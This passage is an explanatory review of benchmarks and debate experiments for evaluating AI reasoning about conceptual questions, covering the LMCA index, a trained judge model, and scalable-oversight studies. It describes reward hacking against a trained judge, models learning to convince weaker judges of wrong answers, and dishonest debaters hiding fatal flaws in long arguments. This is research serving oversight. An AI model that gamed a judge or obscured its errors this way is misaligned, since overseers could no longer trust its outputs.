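As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

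Some models rank differently on the index than on other benchmarks. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. Fable 5's score is partly based on Opus 5's answers, because Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5 for the questions that Fable 5 refused.

We can't compare these scores directly with the 2025 ranking errors, because the LMCA part of the index is Epoch AI's reported correlation with the experts' scores, multiplied by 100. The correlation also compares critiques of different positions, so it uses the whole dataset, including positions with only one critique.

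### Consistent answers and right answers

For ACCoRD, the consistency test, the researchers ask separate copies of a model for probabilities or preference rankings, then check the answers against logical rules. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C shouldn't prefer C to A. Language models generated nearly 14,000 checks of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers reviewed and approved by hand.

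Checking for contradictions avoids the main weakness of LMCA, because no one has to rate an argument. If LMCA's raters all overlook the same flaw, a model can score well by overlooking it too, but whether a model contradicts itself doesn't depend on what raters think. Cooper and colleagues treat a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust its reasoning about those questions.

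A high score is less informative, since consistent beliefs can still be false. A model can even become more consistent by becoming more dogmatic. If it gives a probability of 1 to everything one theory implies and 0 to everything the theory rules out, it never breaks the rules of probability, as long as the theory is consistent and covers every question. This is true even if the model ignores every objection. A failed check also doesn't show which answer is wrong. If a model gives "A and B" a probability of 0.7 and A a probability of 0.6, it could fix the contradiction by changing either number, and someone would need an argument about A or B to decide which one to change.

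DTBench tests reasoning about situations in which an agent faces accurate predictions of its own choices or interacts with copies of itself. Newcomb's problem, with its predictor and two boxes, is the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two, but many related questions have a right answer. One is what evidential decision theory recommends. According to this theory, you should value each option by what you would expect to get if you learned that you had chosen it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

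One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The theory therefore recommends taking one box, and someone who firmly believes in taking both can agree that it does.

The 407 questions that count toward the index all have right answers in this sense. Random guessing would get 40% of them right, according to Epoch AI. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. These don't count because they have no objectively correct answers.

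The scored DTBench questions aren't conceptual questions by the LMCA paper's definition, since people can check the answers. They test whether a model can understand and apply the theories, which it would need to do to judge arguments about them. DTBench is also the easiest part of the index for the best models. Fable 5 got 98% of the questions right, so the benchmark now barely distinguishes the leading models.

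### Training a model on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an attempt to improve a model's ratings by training it on LMCA. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers asked the model to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. LMCA contains expert scores but few explanations for the model to imitate, and writing one for every critique would have taken much more work than scoring it. Before a language model produces a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and the researchers took the average of the digits weighted by these probabilities. If the model gives 6 and 8 a 50% chance each, its rating is 7. This method always gives the same critique the same rating, whereas a model that reasons first can give a different one each time.

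Before training, Qwen did only slightly worse when it rated without reasoning, with a ranking error of 0.108 compared with 0.100 when it reasoned first. The difference was larger for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, whose error was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it, so written reasoning seems to help a strong model judge these critiques.

In training, the target for each critique was a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so the model was penalised only slightly for putting probability on a neighbouring digit and much more for putting it on a distant one. If only the average had mattered, the model could have matched a middling rating by giving the lowest and highest digits a 50% chance each, as if a mediocre critique were either worthless or perfect.

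The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a new copy of Qwen on each split. All five copies did better than the original on critiques they hadn't seen. On average, training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models had the advantage of reasoning before they answered, and the researchers averaged three of their attempts.

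Most of the improvement came from critiques that are clearly bad. The table shows how Qwen rated the worthless critiques in one of the five test sets, meaning those that the expert scored at 0.1 or lower:

| Who wrote the critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before | Scored 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

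Before training, Qwen overrated worthless critiques by both humans and language models, but it overrated the language models' critiques more. Their fluent, confident style may have raised its ratings. LMCA's selection of critiques could also explain part of the difference, because its weak model-written critiques tend to be ones that other model judges had overrated.

Recognising worthless arguments is useful, especially for sorting through large numbers of machine-written ones. But this ability doesn't show that the trained judge can tell a fairly good objection from a very good one, which LMCA's human raters also found hard.

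The trained judge could probably have done better still, because the researchers had stopped training early. In the main experiments, the model went through the training critiques three times. For one of the five divisions, the researchers later trained a copy that went through them twelve times, and its error on new critiques fell much further:

| | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
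| Before training | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The copy that trained longer had fewer critiques to learn from, 262 instead of 343. After twelve passes through them, it reproduced their ratings almost perfectly, so it must also have learned some of the raters' mistakes. It still seems to have improved on new critiques, though one split of the data is weak evidence.

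### Style, rewording and translation

A judge could do well on LMCA without understanding any arguments, by giving low scores to anything that sounds like a chatbot and high scores to long passages in the team's own style. Cooper and colleagues suspect that getting a good score in ways like this wouldn't be very hard.

The researchers who trained the Qwen judge rewrote the critiques and translated them into Mandarin to test whether the judge had only learned to recognise certain phrases. If it had, its advantage over the untrained model should have disappeared when the phrases changed. On the rewritten critiques, the advantage remained, and individual critiques got nearly the same ratings as before.

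The Mandarin results were less clear. The trained judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five test sets. The researchers think this was partly because they stopped training too soon, since longer training helped about as much in Mandarin as in English (see table). But they tried longer training on only one split of the data.

These tests make it unlikely that the judge memorised the wording of its training examples. But rewording and even translation into Mandarin usually preserve other superficial features, such as a critique's length and the number of vague points it makes. The post acknowledges that the judge could be using features like these. Some of them are legitimate reasons for a low score, since LMCA's rubric tells raters to give little credit for generic complaints. But a judge that relied on them would still miss a mistake in the central step of a specific, well-organised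 critique.

The untrained model's ratings also hardly changed when the researchers reworded the critiques. So if superficial features led it to score worthless critiques so highly, rewording probably doesn't remove those features.

Pairs of critiques that differ only in substance would make a better test. A researcher could write several hundred pairs like the two objections to the Aunt Dahlia argument and see how often the trained judge prefers the right one. Measuring the ranking error only on pairs of critiques from the same source would also help, because recognising the author would then give no advantage.

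### What agreement with the experts leaves open

A high LMCA score means that a model rates critiques much as a few experts do, and mainly as Cooper does. If these experts judge well, so does the model, at least on this kind of critique, but the score doesn't measure how well the experts judge.

A model trained on Cooper's ratings might score above the estimated ceiling of 85 by learning to predict some of her quirks. The ceiling applies to a judge who has the best possible judgement but can't predict the raters' quirks. For example, Cooper thought the critique about freedom and people without legs was much weaker than the other three raters did. A model that learned to rate such arguments lower would agree with her more often, but it wouldn't necessarily be a better judge.

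Researchers could check for this by training a judge only on Cooper's ratings and testing it on critiques that several people have rated. If its error against the other raters' scores fell as much as its error against hers, it would have learned something they all share, though that might still be a mistake.

LMCA also doesn't measure how well a model judges whether the position is true, or how its confidence should change after considering all the critiques. A model could therefore rate each objection to utilitarianism sensibly and still be badly mistaken about utilitarianism.

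The index doesn't yet measure how well models write arguments, which is a different skill from recognising good ones. Cooper and colleagues have a method for measuring it, in which one model writes a new critique of a position from LMCA and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and the position's existing critiques with their expert scores. The researchers say these ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add such a measure to the index. However, the second model may have the same blind spots as the first and so approve of its mistakes. In the counterexample study, for instance, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted almost twice as many of its own counterexamples as people did.

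These gaps matter less for some purposes, such as checking whether training has side effects. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train models to be cautious with money and other resources, for example to prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. The idea is that if a cautious AI system turned out to have harmful aims, people could pay it to cooperate, because it would prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on seizing much more. Such training can have unintended effects. For instance, all four models they trained became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues therefore include LMCA and DTBench among their tests for side effects, along with general tests of knowledge and science.

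The relevant result in this comparison is whether a model's score changes. If LMCA's raters are too hard on some kind of argument, this should affect the scores before and after training similarly. The training also didn't use LMCA's ratings, so the models couldn't have learned the raters' habits from it.

### When the judge becomes the target

The researchers who trained the Qwen judge see it as a step toward a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The other model would write critiques, the judge would rate them, and training would make critiques like the highest-rated ones more likely. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, because the model being trained could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. williawa opposes work to speed up progress in conceptual reasoning, and also doubts that such work would make models better at it.

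When good critiques are rare, even a modest error rate can mean that most top-rated critiques are worthless. Suppose a model writes 100 critiques, of which 5 are good and 95 are worthless. The untrained Qwen gave 29% of worthless machine-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more, so it would score about 28 of the 95 that highly. If it also gave all 5 good ones a top score, only 5 of the 33 top-rated critiques, or 15%, would be good.

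The trained judge gave none of the 58 worthless machine-written critiques such a high score, which is a large improvement. But with only 58 examples, its true error rate on critiques like these could easily be as high as 5%. At that rate, it would give top scores to about 5 worthless critiques as well as the 5 good ones, so half of the critiques with top scores would be worthless.

Training a model against the judge is riskier than using the judge to pick from a fixed set of critiques, because training changes what the model writes. Suppose the judge overrates critiques that cite a plausible but irrelevant distinction. At first, perhaps one critique in a thousand does this, too few to show up in any test. But these critiques score well, so training makes the model write more of them, and by the end they might be most of its output. The judge's accuracy on LMCA is weak evidence about this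 risk, because people and earlier models wrote those critiques, and none came from training against this judge, though some had misled other model judges.

Researchers could watch for the problem by having experts rate a sample of new critiques throughout training. If the judge's scores keep rising while the experts' scores don't, the model is exploiting the judge. The researchers could then add the overrated critiques, with the experts' low scores, to the judge's training data, retrain the judge and repeat. This would be slow, because rating 1,000 critiques at 10 minutes each would take an expert almost 170 hours.

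In mathematics or programming, a proof checker or a test can reveal that a high-scoring answer is wrong. For conceptual questions, the last check is a person reading the argument. A model that has learned to write arguments that a judge trained on human ratings scores highly may also have learned to write arguments that the human raters would approve by mistake.

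## Whether hearing arguments leads to better verdicts when the answer is known

The case for scoring arguments also assumes that evaluating arguments helps people reach better verdicts. Nobody can check this on conceptual questions, but when a question has a known answer, researchers can hide it, present arguments and count how many people answer correctly. Most of these experiments use debates between AI systems. People who hear both sides usually do better than people who hear only one. There is less evidence that they do better than people who hear no arguments.

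### Debate before a judge who knows less

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too complicated to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one, which should give the honest side an advantage.

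Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with a reading exam. The judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they couldn't see. Two language models that had the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from it, and software marked which quotes were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, a model that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer:

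| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. As the models became more persuasive, model judges became more accurate when they heard a debate but less accurate when they heard a single adviser. Persuasive skill seems much less likely to mislead a judge when an opponent can reply.

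But these judges couldn't read the story, so a debate could help them just by supplying facts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that in one of Khan and colleagues' tests, judges did better with the quotes alone than with the quotes and the arguments together. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

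### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tried debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with language models as judges. The judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on all nine. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, most judges did better with a debate than without help, but they did best when they read the article themselves.

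On the text questions where nothing was hidden, whether debate helped depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than on its own, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. The weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse after a debate.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a single adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. Debate had little or no advantage on these questions over judges who heard no arguments, which is the more relevant comparison for argument scoring.

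They also read 24 debates after which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 debates were about questions that invite common misconceptions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. Ambiguity also caused the LMCA raters the most trouble, so having an official answer doesn't prevent this problem.

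### Judges who start with opposite beliefs

Belief bias could stop people from learning anything from arguments against their own side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. The debaters and the single advisers were all GPT-4o, with access to scientific sources.

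| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64% | 71% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62% | 69% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63% | 56% |
| Single adviser, sceptical judges | 59% | 64% |

Both groups improved by seven points after a debate, but for the sceptics, debate had no statistically significant advantage over a single adviser. Hearing only one side was most dangerous when a judge started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer: only 49% of these judgements were still right afterwards. The debaters cited evidence the judges may not have seen before, so part of the gain from debate may again have come from new information.

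*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people. It covered technologies that few people know much about, and roughly half the participants began with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while questioning a single adviser left it about the same (51% before and 49% after).

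The gain from debate is smaller than it looks because the judges started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. A debate that only made them doubt their first answers would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. With fewer than a hundred people in this group, their 58% accuracy after reading the debate is hard to distinguish from guessing. But a second group, who read a debate before discussing it with others, went from 52% to 63%. Together, the two groups did clearly better than guessing after reading. Discussion didn't improve the second group's accuracy, which was 62% afterwards.

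Model judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. In another test, Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a true or a false belief about the topic, and put them in panels of three. After the same debates, accuracy rose from 91% to 97% among the copies with the true belief and fell from 11% to 4% among those with the false one. This looks like polarization, but some copies may only have been following their instructions.

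### What a critique adds

LMCA's raters judge single critiques, not whole debates. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a setup closer to LMCA's in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge could see both the problem and the solution.

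In three of the five combinations of models, judges who also heard from a critic accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than judges who heard only from the model that wrote the solution. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said instead of just summarising it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five cases.

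A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for a method that scores critiques one at a time. However, a judge can check a critique of a program by working through an input that the critic says makes the program fail.

A critic can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to convince a weaker judge that its answers to mathematics problems were right. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. But in early trials, the critics learned to win almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

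In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

Recchia and colleagues object that most later experiments measure only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge who rejects a flawed solution because of an imaginary error, and misses the real one, is scored as correct but may well fail on the next problem. They therefore collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban (an invented language), and had experts identify the errors.

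Their programming data shows that an argument can reach the right verdict and still have problems. For each of 648 programs, GPT-4 wrote one argument that the program worked and one that it didn't, so one of the two always reached the right verdict. Programmers found problems in 323 of these 648 correct-verdict arguments. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed those problems, which is a reason to score arguments even when an answer key exists.

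Finding flaws takes judgement, even for experts on factual subjects. Two doctors checked 2,383 sentences in arguments about surgery, nearly always independently. Both found a problem in 598 sentences, and only one did in another 479. They agreed on 80% of the sentences, with a kappa of at least 0.56, about twice the average for pairs of people who rated counterexamples to definitions. But they disagreed on 44% of the sentences in which at least one of them found a problem.

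### Persuasive and wrong

In an experiment with a single adviser, people were poor at telling good advice from bad by the arguments alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. In the early conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

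When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they soon adjusted. A chatbot that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as equally persuasive. They also found little sign that true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, except when people were already very confident in their own answer.

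Larger experiments on political persuasion support the same conclusion. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Like Khan and colleagues' single advisers, these chatbots faced no opponent. Critiques in LMCA are also one-sided because the position's author can't reply, so the rater has to think of the reply.

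### Four months of arguments about extinction

Exchanging arguments doesn't always bring people's views closer together, even when they have plenty of time and a financial incentive to be accurate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to forecast threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they spent four months on the forecasts, and the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

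The Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* says that the experts and superforecasters should have been able to converge by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, but they didn't. At the end, the median expert still put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

The forecasts alone don't show why. The two groups may have disagreed about how strong the arguments were, or they may have agreed about the arguments but started from different priors, like Carla and Dev with their objection to utilitarianism. Separate scores for the main arguments from both groups would help tell these explanations apart.

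The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of them had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. The experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models later reached on three well-known tests, while the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts did better on AI progress, but this doesn't show which group is right about extinction.

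### Flaws that nobody can find

Long arguments pose a deeper problem for debate. Beth Barnes's 2020 post *Debate Update* reports tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, because each step looks sound even though the conclusion is false.

For example, suppose someone multiplies two secret prime numbers of about 300 digits each, and a dishonest debater claims that the product is prime. The debater splits all the possible factors up to the product's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that no number in it divides the product. If all 1,000 claims were true, the product would be prime. The claim about the range containing the smaller secret prime is false, and the other 999 are true.

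A quick mathematical test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Both debaters can therefore know that the argument fails without having a practical way to find the false step, much as Zeno's audience knew that a runner can finish a race but couldn't find the flaw in his argument. If the judge doesn't understand the test and asks the honest debater to name the false step, the debater can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Scoring the steps separately wouldn't help, because each one is 99.9% likely to be true.

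*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives each step a probability. The prover must then pick a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. In the example, the estimator gives every step 99.9%. The prover doesn't know which step is false either, so it can't reliably pick out a mistaken probability, and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

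This protection also makes the method reject some correct arguments. Suppose another number really is prime, and an honest prover argues for this with the same 1,000-step argument. Each step is now certain, but the method can't reliably detect the difference between 99.9% and 100%, so it rejects this argument too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. Their main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

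Long philosophical arguments may often be unstable in this sense. LMCA's raters sometimes couldn't explain differences of almost 0.3 between their scores, and an argument with ten such steps could come out strong or worthless depending on who scored it. Philosophy also usually has no equivalent of the quick test for primes, so people may not know there is a flaw to look for.

### What carries over to conceptual questions

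In several of these experiments, arguments helped by giving judges facts they didn't have. The two sides of a philosophical dispute usually have the same facts, but a judge can still learn something new from an argument, such as an objection they had never thought of. Such an objection is a bit like a quote from a hidden story, except that no software can mark it as genuine.

Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to questions that no program can check. The findings probably apply best to critiques that point out a contradiction or an invalid step, such as the hidden "ought" in the Aunt Dahlia argument, because a judge can verify these directly. The critique about freedom and people without legs relies instead on an intuitive reaction, and a judge who doesn't share that reaction has nothing to verify.

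In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people also learned from the answer key which adviser to trust, and without it they followed bad advice as readily as good. A philosopher who finds the wrong kind of argument convincing may never get this correction. *AI safety via debate* and its successors rely on judges being right often enough to reward honesty, but nobody can measure how often judges are right on conceptual questions. When *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested debates on subjective questions, it had no accuracy to report, and the model judge's prior beliefs significantly influenced who won.

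The successful experiments therefore support only the claim that people can often use opposing arguments to correct their mistakes on questions of fact, even when they start on the wrong side. They don't test argument scoring, because the judges gave verdicts without first scoring each argument. To test it, researchers could show everyone the same debates about questions with known answers and ask half the judges to score every argument before deciding. They could then see whether scoring improved the verdicts and whether the highest-scoring arguments tended to be on the right side.

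A test on conceptual questions would have to use ones that later became testable by experiment, as some questions about deceptive alignment did. Researchers could collect the arguments people made before the experiments and have raters who don't know the results score them. If the highest-rated arguments mostly agreed with the results, the scores would have predicted the correct answers, at least on questions that turned out to be testable.
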